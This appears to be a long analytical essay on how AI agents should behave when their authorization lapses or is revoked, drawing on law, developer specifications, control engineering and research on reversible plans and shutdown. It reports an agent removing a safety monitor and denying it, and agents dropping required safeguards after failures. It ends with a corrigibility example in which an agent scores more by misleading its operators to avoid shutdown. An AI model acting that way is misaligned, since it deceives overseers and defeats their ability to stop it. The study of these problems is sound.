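Sometimes the owner knows about the problem but doesn't answer. In *The Winson*, decided by the House of Lords in the early 1980s, salvors took wheat off a stranded ship and stored it in Manila. Its owner knew but gave no instructions about storage. The Lords let the salvors recover the storage cost, mainly because they had a duty to take care of goods in their possession. Keeping the wheat dry was a much smaller step than selling it.

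Many countries in continental Europe have a broader doctrine called negotiorum gestio, the management of another person's affairs without a mandate. The textbook case is a neighbor who calls a plumber to a flooded house while the owner is on holiday. Max-EuP 2012's *Management of Another’s Affairs without a Mandate (Negotiorum Gestio)* gives more unusual examples, such as buying a stamp for a collector without being asked. According to the entry, European countries' approaches vary widely, and modern common law grants similar remedies only in very specific circumstances.

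In Germany, the helper must act as the principal's interests require, taking into account the principal's real or presumed wishes. If the helper should have realized that the principal would object to the intervention, the helper must pay for any damage it causes, even if they did the work carefully (LawEuro's *Agency without specific authorisation*). The helper must also tell the principal about the intervention as soon as possible and wait for a decision, unless waiting is dangerous. Swiss law makes helpers liable for negligence but judges them more leniently if they acted to avert imminent damage, according to droit-bilingue.ch.

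A revocation is strong evidence of what the principal wants, but it doesn't settle every detail. If the finance director cancels a payment run, sending the remaining 40 payments plainly goes against the director's wishes. If a manager cancels a deployment while server 41 is half-installed, the manager probably doesn't want that server to keep taking customers. Taking it out of use would fit the manager's presumed wishes much better than finishing the installation. Even then, German law would require the helper to ask first if there was time.

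### When a government's money runs out

US federal agencies lose authority to spend when Congress fails to pass a funding law in time. The Antideficiency Act forbids them to spend money that Congress has not provided. It also bars them from accepting unpaid work, except in emergencies involving human life or property. In 1990 Congress narrowed the exception, so that ongoing, regular work qualifies only if suspending it would imminently threaten life or property.

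The act doesn't mention the work of closing an office. In 1980 Attorney General Benjamin Civiletti concluded that agencies could still do what was necessary to close in an orderly way, since Congress could hardly have meant employees to just walk out. The White House Office of Management and Budget now requires each agency to write a plan in advance, stating which employees will keep working and why, and estimating how long closing will take. Employees without an exception usually get up to half a day to secure their files and hand over urgent work, but not to finish their projects.

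The shutdown permission covers nearly everyone but lasts only hours, while the emergency exception covers fewer people and can last as long as the funding gap. A software agent could need the shutdown permission to hand over a list of unpaid suppliers, which takes minutes, or the emergency exception to watch an industrial furnace, which someone may have to do for weeks.

During the US government shutdown from October 1 to November 12, 2025, air traffic controllers and airport security officers kept working without pay under an exception for jobs that protect life. As the weeks passed, more controllers stayed away, and in November the FAA ordered airlines to cut flights at 40 major airports. The exception that let controllers work did not provide the money they needed to live on. An AI agent with permission to wind down its task could have the same problem if its computing budget ran out before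 it reached a safe state.

The sharpest dispute over the exception was about layoffs. The government's personnel office told agencies that employees could carry out layoffs during the shutdown as excepted work, and on October 10 agencies sent notices to about 4,000 people. Unions sued, arguing among other things that dismissing staff does not protect life or property. Susan Illston, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the layoffs on October 15 and extended her order later that month. The law Congress passed to end the shutdown then required the government to reverse the layoffs.

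At first, the budget office and the agencies had decided for themselves which of their work was exempt. The unions could challenge that decision because the government had put it in writing and the people it affected knew about it. Without a similar record, an AI agent's claim that its next action was protective would be very hard to contest.

### What AI developers ask of their models

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. Its highest priority is that Claude should be "broadly safe", which includes "not actively undermining appropriately sanctioned humans acting as a check on AI systems". For example, if such a person tells Claude to stop an action, Anthropic wants it to stop even if it is confident that the person is wrong. Claude may object, but it may not evade the order.

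In its guidance, Anthropic also asks Claude to raise doubts before starting a task rather than abandon it midway, because an incomplete action can do more harm than either finishing or never starting. This advice concerns a model's own second thoughts, and does not permit an agent to finish server 41 after a manager has told it to stop.

The constitution also covers compromised principals, for example when someone has stolen the model. If Claude has strong evidence of this, Anthropic wants it to withdraw its help and become passive, but not to deceive anyone, sabotage their work or resist shutdown. Passivity is close to ideal for a payments agent but may not be for an agent steering a machine, as the experience of passengers on the ring road in Wuhan shows.

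OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, addresses expiry more directly in a section on the "scope of autonomy" added in September 2025. A scope sets out what an agent may do, which side effects are acceptable and when the agent must pause for approval. It must also include a shutdown timer, which is a time or condition after which the agent stops unless the user agrees to an extension. The timer works like a lease that the model may not extend on its own.

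OpenAI rewrote the Model Spec in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the company wants its models to use judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining faithful to "human intent and oversight". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new text similar to the old in philosophy and practice. A new section asks the model to actively support oversight, correction and shutdown. Another addition tells it not to get around a restriction through delegation or indirect action. An agent that has lost permission to send payments would therefore not be allowed to ask another agent to send them.

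In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI wants the model to consider what a user might want on reflection, but not to treat that prediction "as a decision the user has already made". Under this rule, an agent that is almost certain the finance director would renew its expired token has good reason to ask for a renewal, but should not carry on without one. German law is a little more permissive, because it lets an agent depart from instructions without waiting for an answer if the principal would probably approve and delay is dangerous.

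The update may also have weakened one protection. OpenAI moved the instruction to control and communicate side effects from the root level, which nobody outside the company can override, to the user level, where users can. Mowshowitz regrets the change but cites an assessment by Anthropic's Claude Opus model that it makes no practical difference. OpenAI's models must still treat side effects as real unless told otherwise, even in what appears to be a test.

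The two companies also differ in method. Mowshowitz describes the Model Spec as a set of principles and rules of action, and the constitution as more concerned with character. Askell and colleagues generally prefer judgment to strict rules, but they accept that rules make sense when mistakes would do serious harm or when a lack of firm commitments would encourage manipulation. Lapses often meet both conditions. A wrong payment can be hard to recover, and an attacker who knows an agent makes exceptions in emergencies can invent an emergency. By Anthropic's criteria, then, a firm rule seems to suit lapses better than case-by-case judgment.

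Neither document guarantees what a model will do. Askell and colleagues warn that training is difficult and that Claude may not always live up to the constitution. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). A week before the update, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

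### Two European laws on stopping

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies, not on models. Article 14 requires the maker of a high-risk AI system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Where appropriate, the person overseeing it must be able to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure. A button that only cuts the power would therefore not meet this requirement where a sudden stop is dangerous.

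The act doesn't define a safe state, so the maker has to define one for each system. It also covers only high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and running critical infrastructure. A program that pays a company's suppliers would probably not be included. The article also relies on a person to press the button, and it has no rule for an agent whose authority runs out overnight while nobody is watching.

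Article 14 was due to apply from August 2, 2026 for high-risk uses such as hiring, and a year later for AI in regulated products such as lifts. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move the dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028.

Under the EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 20, 2027, a failed or faulty connection to a machine with wireless controls must not create a hazard. Where safety requires it, a remotely controlled vehicle must also stop automatically if the driver loses control or if the vehicle receives no validation signal (a heartbeat) within a set time. For mobile machines that drive themselves, such as some farm vehicles, the regulation provides for a human supervisor who can remotely stop or start the machine, or move it to a safe position.

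The two requirements can conflict in practice. The manufacturer of a remote-controlled digger has to foresee where an automatic stop would be dangerous, such as on a railway crossing, and either make the link more reliable there or keep the digger away. Neither law lets the machine's software choose to continue the job when the link fails.

### Who answers for a wrong decision?

An AI agent is not an agent in the legal sense. The American Law Institute defines agency as a relationship between two persons, in which the agent consents to act for the principal, and in its commentary treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. If a payments agent makes a wrong payment, the company that ran it is responsible, and perhaps the developer is too.

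The legal rules depend on consequences for the person who decides. The railway company had to pay for the tomatoes. A German helper who ignores the owner's wishes may have to pay for the damage, and a US official who knowingly breaks the Antideficiency Act can in principle go to prison. A person considering an exception therefore has a reason to be careful and to phone first. An AI agent has no money to lose. Liability can still influence the company that deploys it, but only if the company can predict and change what the agent will do.

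Courts also review these decisions one at a time, after hearing from the people involved. The bookkeeper can explain why she thought a delay was dangerous, and a judge can compare her account with what a sensible person would have done. A model's account of its own reasons may be wrong, so a court would have to rely on whatever logs were kept. If thousands of companies use the same model, it may make the same misjudgment at all of them before a court hears the first case.

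Human agents also tend to have better evidence. They can ask to see a death certificate or telephone the family, while an AI agent may have only an email that anyone could have sent. A legal duty to act when delay is dangerous would therefore give power to anyone who could convince the AI agent of the danger. Any exception that the agent judges for itself has this weakness.

The limits on these duties are easier to apply to software than the duties themselves. A principal could let an agent take a server out of use after a lapse but not install anything on it, and could require the agent to stop as soon as a named person takes over. The services could enforce both limits without relying on the agent's judgment of the emergency. Indian law requires a human agent to take "all reasonable steps", which leaves room for good sense, but a server can't check whether a step is reasonable, so somebody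 has to turn that phrase into a list of permitted commands before the lapse.

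## How can a task be arranged so that a lapse does little harm?

An agent can avoid many harmful lapses by following a reserve rule, under which it starts a step only if its remaining authority covers that step plus the longest route from there to a safe state. Otherwise, it must renew its authority first.

Suppose an agent has 12 minutes of authority left. Its next step takes 9 minutes, and compensating for that step takes 6. If the step went wrong at the very end, the agent would have only 3 minutes left to compensate for it, so it must get at least 3 more before starting. If the principal refuses, the agent has nothing to clean up, because it asked before it changed anything.

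In symbols, the agent may start only if

R ≥ s + u + ε

An agent should start a step only if R ≥ s + u + ε, where R is the time left on its authorization, s is the longest the step may take, u is the longest the agent may need to reach a safe state from any point in the step, and ε is an allowance for clock error. The rule uses the longest time to reach safety because the agent can't know in advance where the step will fail, and a half-copied database may take longer to clean up than a finished copy. A train approaching the end of its movement authority follows the same rule, measured in meters.

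Dividing the step can remove the need to renew authorization. Suppose the agent splits the 9 minutes of work into three parts, each taking 3 minutes to do and 2 to undo. If every part ends in a safe state, the agent only has to undo the latest one. But if only the finished step is safe, it has to undo all the work so far.

| Part | Authority left at the start | Needed if every part ends safely | Needed if only the whole step does |
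|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 min | 5 min | 5 min |
| 2 | 9 min | 5 min | 7 min |
| 3 | 6 min | 5 min | 9 min |

In the last column, the agent can't start part 3. It can wait up to 2 minutes for a renewal, but then it must use its last 4 minutes to undo the first two parts.

The rule can fail if its time estimates are too short. An airline's website may be slowest on a day when many people are cancelling, so developers should use the longest times they have measured, plus a margin, rather than averages. The remaining authority must also include the right permissions. If cancelling flights needs a different permission from booking them, having six minutes left to book won't let the agent cancel.

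### Money and sudden revocation

The same rule applies to money. An agent that books travel and has $1,000 left in its budget shouldn't make an $880 booking if cancelling could cost $150 in fees, because it might need $1,030. It can't count on refunds, which may take days to arrive. Agents may also need to reserve some computing budget, or some requests if their access token limits how many they can make.

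An agent's authority can have a budget as well as a time limit. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) describes agents that borrow extra permissions for limited periods, such as 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing. Holding these permissions uses up a budget, and when it reaches zero, the issuer withdraws them all at once. An agent could run out of budget before a permission expires, so it would have to check both the budget and the time left before each step.

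Reserving time does not help if the principal can revoke the agent's authority without warning. Developers then have to keep the task close to a safe state throughout, often by reordering the work. For example, if the agent takes a server out of use before installing anything on it, a revocation halfway through leaves that server idle rather than broken and still serving customers.

If revocations arrive at a steady rate, an installation that exposes customers to a half-finished server for 4 minutes is about 48 times as likely to be interrupted during that exposure as one that exposes them for 5 seconds while the server goes back into use.

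Some steps can't be made safe this way, so their cleanup has to run without the agent's main authority. The receiving service can do the cleanup, as an exchange does when it cancels a disconnected firm's orders, or the principal can authorize it separately in advance.

### Backup controllers

Control engineers have long worked on the similar problem of how to use powerful software they can't fully verify. In the Simplex architecture, an advanced controller normally runs the machine, with a simple, verified controller as a backup. A decision module switches between the two.

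*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines two kinds of state that determine when to switch. An admissible state satisfies all the safety limits. A recoverable state is an admissible one from which the backup controller can keep the machine safe from then on. The module must switch while the state is still recoverable, so it commonly allows a margin for how far the machine could move before the next check.

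A state can be admissible without being recoverable. A car traveling at 20 m/s, 15 meters from a wall, hasn't hit anything yet, but if its brakes slow it at 8 m/s², it needs 25 meters to stop. If it also has no room to steer, no available maneuver can avoid the crash. Roboticists call this an inevitable collision state.

The agent with 12 minutes left could get into a similar position if it ignored the reserve rule. Once it was more than 6 minutes into the step, it would have too little time left for the 6-minute cleanup. It might still finish the step, but it could no longer guarantee a safe state if the step failed.

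A backup can be very simple. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which keeps fighter aircraft from flying into the ground. Its backup controller performs a fixed maneuver, rolling the aircraft and pulling up. The equivalent for a deployment might be a short script that takes the current server out of use.

For more complicated tasks, a language model may need to write the cleanup plan as it works, so nobody can verify it beforehand. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) showed in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that checks during operation can replace advance proof that a backup controller is safe. With these checks, neural networks in one case study steered groups of simulated F-16s without a collision, although the networks occasionally gave unsafe commands. For an AI agent, a separate program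 could check before each step that the latest cleanup plan uses only permitted commands and ends in a safe state. If the plan failed the check, the agent would keep the last approved plan and not take the step.

This would be weaker than the original guarantee. Mehmood and colleagues could prove their result because they had a mathematical model of how aircraft move, whereas nobody has such a model of a company's suppliers, banks and customers.

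### Plans that can be aborted

AI researchers have also studied how to keep an agent's actions reversible. In reinforcement learning, a robot learns by trial and error, and a person often has to return it to its starting position between attempts. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained one policy to do the task and another to reset it. The system also learned to estimate how well a reset would work from each state, and it aborted the task when it was about to enter a state it could not reverse, so it needed far fewer manual resets. A payments agent could not safely learn this way on real accounts, because it would fail to recover some payments while learning.

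*Abortable plans* (Yudkowsky, 2016), a short entry on an AI alignment website, distinguishes switching off an AI from aborting its plan. In its example, an AI told to paint a car pink starts by building nanomachines that copy themselves. A shutdown button stops the AI but perhaps not the nanomachines. An abort button works only if the AI built the nanomachines so that they can all destroy themselves on command. The half-finished plan and the abort should together affect the world as little as possible.

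Killing the payments agent's process also did not stop the scheduled payments or the Monday job. To make its plan abortable, the agent would have to create each of them with an end date and a way to cancel it.

OpenAI's 2023 white paper *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* suggests a fallback for an agent arranging a meeting for five people. Before it sends invitations, the agent starts a script that will warn anyone already invited if the agent is shut down. The hard part is keeping the script up to date as the task grows. OpenAI also expected that some fallbacks would need an agent to run them.

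### What a wind-down grant should permit

If the cleanup needs separate permissions, the principal can issue a wind-down grant before the task starts. For the deployment, the grant might let its holder read the state of the server the agent was working on, take that server out of use and write a report, all within 10 minutes. For the payments, it might let the holder only look up payments already sent and hand over the list.

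Marla and Bhatnagar (2026), in *Permission to Retry*, tested a narrow grant of this kind. In their example, a service makes a refund, but the confirmation gets lost and the person who started the refund then loses permission to make changes. A separate permission to look up earlier requests stays valid. They tested each of four recovery policies on 42 cases, which combined 14 sequences of events with three kinds of payment service. They ran every case on two popular frameworks, LangGraph and Temporal, and got the same outcomes on both.

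| Recovery policy | Cases handled correctly on each framework |
|---|---|
| Retry under the earlier approval | 30 of 42 |
| Check for current permission, then retry | 36 of 42 |
| Retry with the original idempotency key | 31 of 42 |
| Look up the first request and never resend it | 42 of 42 |

The last policy completed 21 refunds, correctly refused 15 and left six unresolved. It kept those six reserved against their approvals so that nobody could use the approvals again. The tests used scripted actions and a simulated service, so they show that the logic works but not how a language model would use the permission.

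*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes a broader rule. Any policy that authorizes an action would also authorize its compensation if the conditions for the action later ceased to hold, and actions without a compensation would need explicit approval. The principal would then not have to write a separate grant for every action. But since cancelling has downsides of its own, automatic permission to compensate could cover more than the principal meant to allow. The principal can avoid this by reviewing the compensation along with the action. *POLAR* supports this by working out the recovery sequence for a proposed action and showing it before anyone approves the action.

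An attacker who controlled the deployment agent could use a broad wind-down grant to take all 100 servers out of service. The grant should therefore cover only the server the agent had already recorded as unfinished, and the principal should be able to revoke it.

An agent might also keep its cleanup powers by never finishing the cleanup. *Lingering Authority* (2026) addresses this problem in temporary permissions for coding agents. Under its rule, a permission ends when an observable event shows that the permission's purpose is over, before the agent can plan another action with it. The agent then needs a new grant to regain the same power. A wind-down grant could end as soon as the server was out of use, or at the 10-minute limit if that came first. Whoever issued the grant should enforce both limits, so that they don't depend on the agent's cooperation.

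### Leaving the cleanup to a supervisor

If the agent has crashed or the principal no longer trusts it, a separate supervisor program, like the Undo Agent in STRATUS, can hold the permission to wind down the task instead. Adding another powerful program creates risk, so its powers should stay inactive until a lapse occurs.

*HearthNet* (2026) describes a supervisor for AI agents that run a smart home. When an agent misses two heartbeats in a row, the supervisor reads a shared log and sorts the agent's subtasks into confirmed, in-flight and blocked. It closes the confirmed ones. It gives an in-flight subtask to another agent only if that agent can do it and can get a new lease under current rules. Otherwise the subtask waits in a queue or goes to a person. If the first agent restarts and sends a command under an old lease, the supervisor rejects it.

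If authorization lapses while a subtask is in progress, reissuing the subtask is harmless when all it does is turn off a lamp. If the subtask is a payment, the supervisor would first have to check whether it had already gone through, because reissuing it could pay the recipient twice.

The supervisor also has to know that the old agent has stopped. *LeaseGuard* (2026) points out that an expired lease doesn't show this. In its tests, a version that relied on expiry alone let a new task displace one that was still running properly. The supervisor should therefore set up a fence before it changes anything on server 41.

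Using the same language model for both roles would weaken the protection, because both could misread the same situation. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) explains that redundant copies can share faults, especially in components that use machine learning, and that using different methods reduces this risk. The supervisor should therefore be an ordinary script where possible.

### Checking authority again during recovery

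Recovery can also lead an agent to act on authority that has ended, for example if it restores an earlier state and relies on an approval it finds there. *The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines what agents do when a safeguard fails partway through a task, such as when an agent must scan a file before uploading it but the scanner is down. In 756 runs with seven models, agents dropped a required protection after such a failure 50 times, and in 39 of those runs they still completed the task.

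Ma and colleagues built ARGUS, a system that attaches each requirement to the action it protects. For example, if a file must be scanned before it is uploaded, the agent may choose another scanner but can't upload the file without a valid scan. They compared no protection, blocking alone, and blocking with guidance about permitted alternatives. All 97 losses of protection occurred in the runs without ARGUS. When the safeguard failed, GPT-4o mini safely completed 21 of 33 tasks with guidance, compared with 9 of 35 with blocking alone.

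A further test changed the authorization between planning and action. The changes included revocation, expiry, a narrower scope and an unresponsive authorization service. The test covered files, uploads, database queries and payments, and compared a version of ARGUS that kept the authorization it had at the start with one that rechecked it before every sensitive operation.

| Test | Authorization fixed at the start | Authorization rechecked |
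|---|---|---|
| Operations under outdated authority that ARGUS rejected | 0 of 112 | 112 of 112 |
| Legitimate recoveries that succeeded | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Legitimate recoveries that succeeded after the agent refreshed outdated evidence | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |

The zero is unsurprising because the first version could not detect a change in authority. The more useful result is that the second version rejected every outdated operation without blocking legitimate recovery. These cases were scripted and ran on local systems, so they didn't test how a model plans a recovery or how quickly a revocation reaches a remote service.

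Rejecting operations when the authorization service is down makes sense for payments, but it would also block a cleanup that depended on the same service. The receiving service should therefore be able to verify a wind-down grant for an urgent cleanup by itself, and the grant should expire quickly to limit the damage if a revocation can't get through.

### Records and notices

A supervisor or a person can take over only if the agent has left a usable record. Before each step, the agent's program should write down what it is about to do, which grant permits it, how to check the result and how to undo it. The record should also include who takes over and any deadlines, such as the last hour for cancelling a hotel without charge.

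Many agents keep such information where it can easily disappear. Developers often run agents in containers, packaged environments that they replace with each update. *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget* (2026) examined 265 deployments that needed to keep information when a container was replaced and found that 110 (41.5%) did not ensure this. An update in the middle of a payment run could erase the only record of payment 41. The handover record therefore belongs in separate storage that the agent can add to but not delete from.

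In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) measured how much a durable record matters by interrupting actions that language models had proposed. A system that recorded each action before and after sending it recovered in all 300 applicable trials. Without those records and the duplicate checks that relied on them, it recovered in 200. In a separate set of 170 trials, the version without records left every change orphaned, meaning the outside service had made the change but the agent's system had no final record of it. Duplicate protection at the service still prevented actions from being carried out twice, but it didn't show what had happened.

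When an agent's authority ends, the agent should receive a notice of what has ended, when and why, and what it may still do. The reason can determine who cleans up. After an ordinary expiry, the agent might use its wind-down grant while it waits for a renewal. If the principal suspects an attack, the notice should also end that grant and activate the supervisor's. In that case, the security team may prefer to withhold the reason, since an attacker could read it.

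*ZeroGate* (2026) recommends that an operator's screen show whether an action is waiting for authority, was rejected, or was sent with an unknown result, because each case needs a different response.

Notices greatly reduced unauthorized actions in Santos-Grueiro's tests, but they can't replace enforcement. In 68 runs, Ma and colleagues saw agents keep planning unprotected operations after a verification tool correctly reported that a safeguard was missing.

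### Cutting authority at every step

Developers can find out whether these arrangements work by ending the agent's authority at each point in a trial run. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) provides a model for this, with a table that gives a recovery rule for each point at which a system might crash. A similar table for server 41 might look like this:

| When authority ends | What the test should find afterwards |
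|---|---|
| Before the agent takes the server out of use | The old version, serving customers |
| During the installation | An idle server, marked for repair |
| After the installation but before the checks | An idle server with the new version, marked as unchecked |
| After the server returns to use but before the agent records it | A working server, which the supervisor identifies by looking it up |

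Each row needs separate tests for expiry, revocation with a notice, silent revocation and lost contact, which makes 16 tests for one server. The developers should also test an interrupted cleanup, because the supervisor's credential can expire too.

An undo that works in ordinary conditions may fail in the middle of a task. Waghmare and Sufi tested the documented way to reverse a commit (a saved set of changes to code) in Git. When the commit completed a pending merge of two versions, reversing it did not fully restore the pending merge. A test that started from a project with no unfinished work would have missed this.

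Test results also need careful interpretation. *UndoBench* (2026) uses 36 business workflows and 36 fault scenarios to measure an agent's ability to recover separately from its ability to do the task, so an agent that can't do the task at all isn't counted as one that recovers badly. *SSCBench* (2026) adds that two runs can have the same fault and outcome even though the agent had different information in each, so a lapse test should record what the agent could have known.

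These safeguards can also fail or slow the system down. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the Simplex guarantee holds only if the backup controller and the decision module run correctly. Xu's full system handled about one-seventh as many actions in a given time as the simplest version. It also did not mark an action as complete without saved evidence, so when Xu caused evidence saving to fail, 75 of 100 trials ended unresolved.

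One simple part of Xu's system, a check that rejected invalid authority, blocked all 100 unauthorized actions on its own, as the full system did, with no measured loss of speed. If every step of a task is easy to reverse, that check and a durable log may be enough. A wind-down grant and a supervisor are worth their extra risk mainly when someone has to act soon after a lapse to prevent harm.

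## Without prior instructions, should an agent stop, wait, finish or undo?

An agent that has no instructions for what to do when its authorization lapses should usually stop making changes and ask, because continuing against the principal's wishes tends to do more harm than pausing. If stopping would itself injure someone or destroy something, the agent should do just enough to end that danger and then stop.

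### Comparing two mistakes

Let p be the chance that someone withdrew the agent's authority deliberately, W the harm of continuing if they did, and H the harm of halting. Suppose that continuing does no harm if the lapse was a mere fault, such as a token that nobody remembered to renew. The expected harm is then pW if the agent continues and H if it halts, so continuing is better only when

p < H / W

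For example, halting a deployment might cost an online shop $2,000 in lost sales. If the manager cancelled the deployment because the new version loses orders, continuing might cost $50,000. The threshold is 2,000 / 50,000, or 4%. An agent that estimates a 10% chance of deliberate withdrawal should halt, because continuing would cost $5,000 on average, compared with $2,000 for halting.

The threshold falls if continuing after a fault also has a cost, F, for example because the agent is using an old price list. Continuing is then better only when p < (H − F) / (W − F). If F is $500, the threshold is about 3%.

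To estimate p, the agent needs to know how often people withdraw authority and what a withdrawal looks like. Suppose 20 of an agent's last 1,000 lapses were deliberate and the other 980 were faults. With no other evidence, p is 2%, which is below the threshold. But if the service rejected the token well before its expiry time, as it did in all 20 deliberate withdrawals and 98 of the faults, p is 20 / 118, or 17%, and the agent should halt. Few companies are likely to keep such records, so in practice p would often be a guess.

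The table applies the model to the three running cases, with invented figures.

| Choice | H | W | Continue if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the other 40 payments, or hold them | $400 in late fees | $200,000 if the invoices are false | 0.2% |
| Finish server 41, or leave it half-installed and serving customers | $2,000 | $500 | Any value |
| Finish server 41, or take it out of use | $20 | $500 | 4% |
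| Fly the drone's planned route, or fly home | $300 to repeat the flight | $10,000 if firefighting aircraft need the airspace | 3% |

To continue, the payments agent would have to be more than 99.8% sure that nobody had withdrawn its authority, and no error code can make it that sure. The drone can continue more often because an owner is unlikely to cancel a flight by cutting the control link.

The two rows for server 41 differ only in how the agent would halt instead of finishing. If the agent considers only the worst way to halt, finishing looks right even when its authorization has certainly been revoked. H should therefore be the harm of the least harmful halt available.

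An agent needs much stronger evidence of a withdrawal to undo work than to halt it. Suppose an agent has booked a flight and then loses its authority. If the traveler still wants the trip, cancelling the flight and rebooking it costs $300. If not, cancelling today instead of leaving it to the traveler tomorrow saves $100. Cancelling is better only when the probability p that the traveler no longer wants the trip satisfies 100p > 300(1 − p), or p > 75%. The saving is small because the traveler can usually cancel later, so undoing at once makes sense mainly when a deadline is about to pass.

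### What an answer is worth

An agent that can reach its principal can ask what to do instead of guessing. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes a robot that can act, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait while a human decides whether to switch it off. The robot aims to do what is best for the human but isn't sure what that is. If the human always makes the right choice, waiting is never worse than acting or switching itself off, because the human's decision shows whether the plan was good.

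The same reasoning applies to a lapse. An answer lets the agent halt only if the principal really has withdrawn its authority, so the expected harm falls to pH plus the cost of the delay. The benefit of asking, before subtracting that cost, is

min{(1 − p)H, p(W − H)}

Here (1 − p)H is the saving compared with halting, and p(W − H) is the saving compared with continuing. With H at $2,000 and W at $50,000, the results are:

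| p | Expected harm of continuing | Harm of halting | Expected harm after an answer | Most that asking is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $500 | $2,000 | $20 | $480 |
| 4% | $2,000 | $2,000 | $80 | $1,920 |
| 10% | $5,000 | $2,000 | $200 | $1,800 |
| 50% | $25,000 | $2,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Asking is worth most at the 4% threshold, where halting and continuing are equally costly. If each minute of delay costs $50, an agent at 10% could justify waiting up to 36 minutes for an answer that is sure to come. If the chance of a reply is only 50%, and the agent halts when none comes, asking is worth half as much and the limit falls to 18 minutes.

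The agent can ask whether it is still authorized through any channel its principal has provided, such as a status tool or an on-call manager's phone number. The answer can go out of date before the agent acts on it, so the service must still check authority at the commit point, as Santos-Grueiro argues.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues distinguish a human pressing an agent's off switch from a lightning strike that has the same effect. Only the human's action is evidence of what the human wants. A network fault is like the lightning strike, and a token that expires on schedule is somewhat like it. A revocation is like the human pressing the switch, so an agent that receives one has little left to ask except how to stop safely.

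The result depends on the human choosing well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch. An agent can also ask too often. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that a robot too uncertain about what the human wants will defer so often that it is no longer useful. A finance director who is asked about each of 100 payments may start approving them without reading the questions.

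### A crane with a load in the air

Suppose an agent is operating a crane on a building site, and a load hangs over a walkway with people on it. The brake is faulty, so only the motor is holding the load up. The site manager revokes the agent's authority, and the agent confirms that the order is genuine, so p is 1. The only remaining question is whether the agent may do anything before it stops.

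One position is that an agent should always stop at once. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), in the version before the October 2026 rewrite, comes close to this. It requires the model to keep strictly to the agreed scope, with no exceptions even for actions that seem to be in the user's best interest. Such a rule is predictable, and nobody can talk an agent out of it by claiming an emergency. It also means that the work of making a stop safe has to be done before the task begins. OpenAI suggests backing up data before an irreversible step, doing a trial run, and documenting how to reverse changes, in case someone shuts the system down abruptly.

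Anthropic also wants Claude to obey orders to stop, partly because this "null action" is rarely harmful. That is nearly always true for a payments agent, but on the building site, cutting the crane's motor drops the load and endangers the people on the walkway. A defender of the rule could reply that nobody should have relied on the agent to hold up a load. That is good advice for the crane's designers, but a crane already built that way would still drop its load when the agent obeyed.

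Another position is that the agent may wind down within narrow limits. On this view, the manager's order ends the construction work but doesn't require the agent to drop the load. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) show in *Corrigibility* why "shut down" needs a definition. Their example is an AI that has started to construct a building. It may endanger people nearby if it immediately stops controlling its heavy machinery, but if it has to take down everything it has built, parts of the AI must stay active for hours or days.

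If nobody has issued a wind-down grant, the limits have to come from a general default. A reasonable default would let the agent deal only with the step it was in the middle of, using only the access it already had for that step. The agent would make the smallest change that ends the danger, report what it did, and stop. The crane agent would lower the load onto the nearest clear ground. It would not dismantle the building, because a cleanup that lasts for days is a new project that needs its own approval. If the crane rejected its commands, the agent would warn people but not look for another credential.

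This position is weaker if the agent is the reason for the revocation, as it may be. If the manager believes that an attacker controls the crane, even lowering the load could be part of the attack. A short time limit reduces this risk but does not remove it. A crane that could lower its load without the agent would be much better.

The last position is that the agent should judge each case. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, defines the problem of designing agents that shut down properly relative to particular circumstances, because the desirable behavior may vary with them. Anthropic also acknowledges that rules can work badly in situations nobody anticipated. An agent that used judgment might notice a worker on the clear ground and swing the load aside, while one following a fixed procedure might not. But it might also decide to finish the half-built wall because a storm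 could knock it down. Almost any unfinished task will do some harm if nobody returns to it, so an agent looking for a reason to continue can usually find one.

The manager may also know something that the agent doesn't. Suppose the agent warns that the load will fall, and the manager repeats the order to stop immediately, perhaps because the cable is about to snap. The agent should obey, since the manager now knows what stopping will do. The agent's own judgment is most useful when there is no time for this exchange, much as legal necessity mainly protects people who cannot get instructions.

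Winding down within narrow limits handles the crane best of the three positions. For most software tasks, it gives the same result as always stopping, because halting is already safe. An agent with 40 unsent payments would send none of them under either rule, because there is no dangerous situation to end.

### Why the agent should not judge alone

An agent trained to complete tasks has an incentive to finish. Soares and colleagues call an AI system "corrigible" if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it or switch it off, and they show how hard it is to give a system incentives to cooperate. They consider an agent that chooses whichever action has the highest expected score. It scores points for its task if nobody presses its shutdown button, and a fixed number of points for shutting down if somebody does.

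Suppose the task is worth 10 points and there is a 50% chance that someone will press the button. The agent can work normally, or spend one point's worth of effort on misleading its operators, which cuts the chance to 10%.

| Points for shutting down | Expected score if it works normally | Expected score if it misleads its operators |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.0 | 8.3 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 9.1 |

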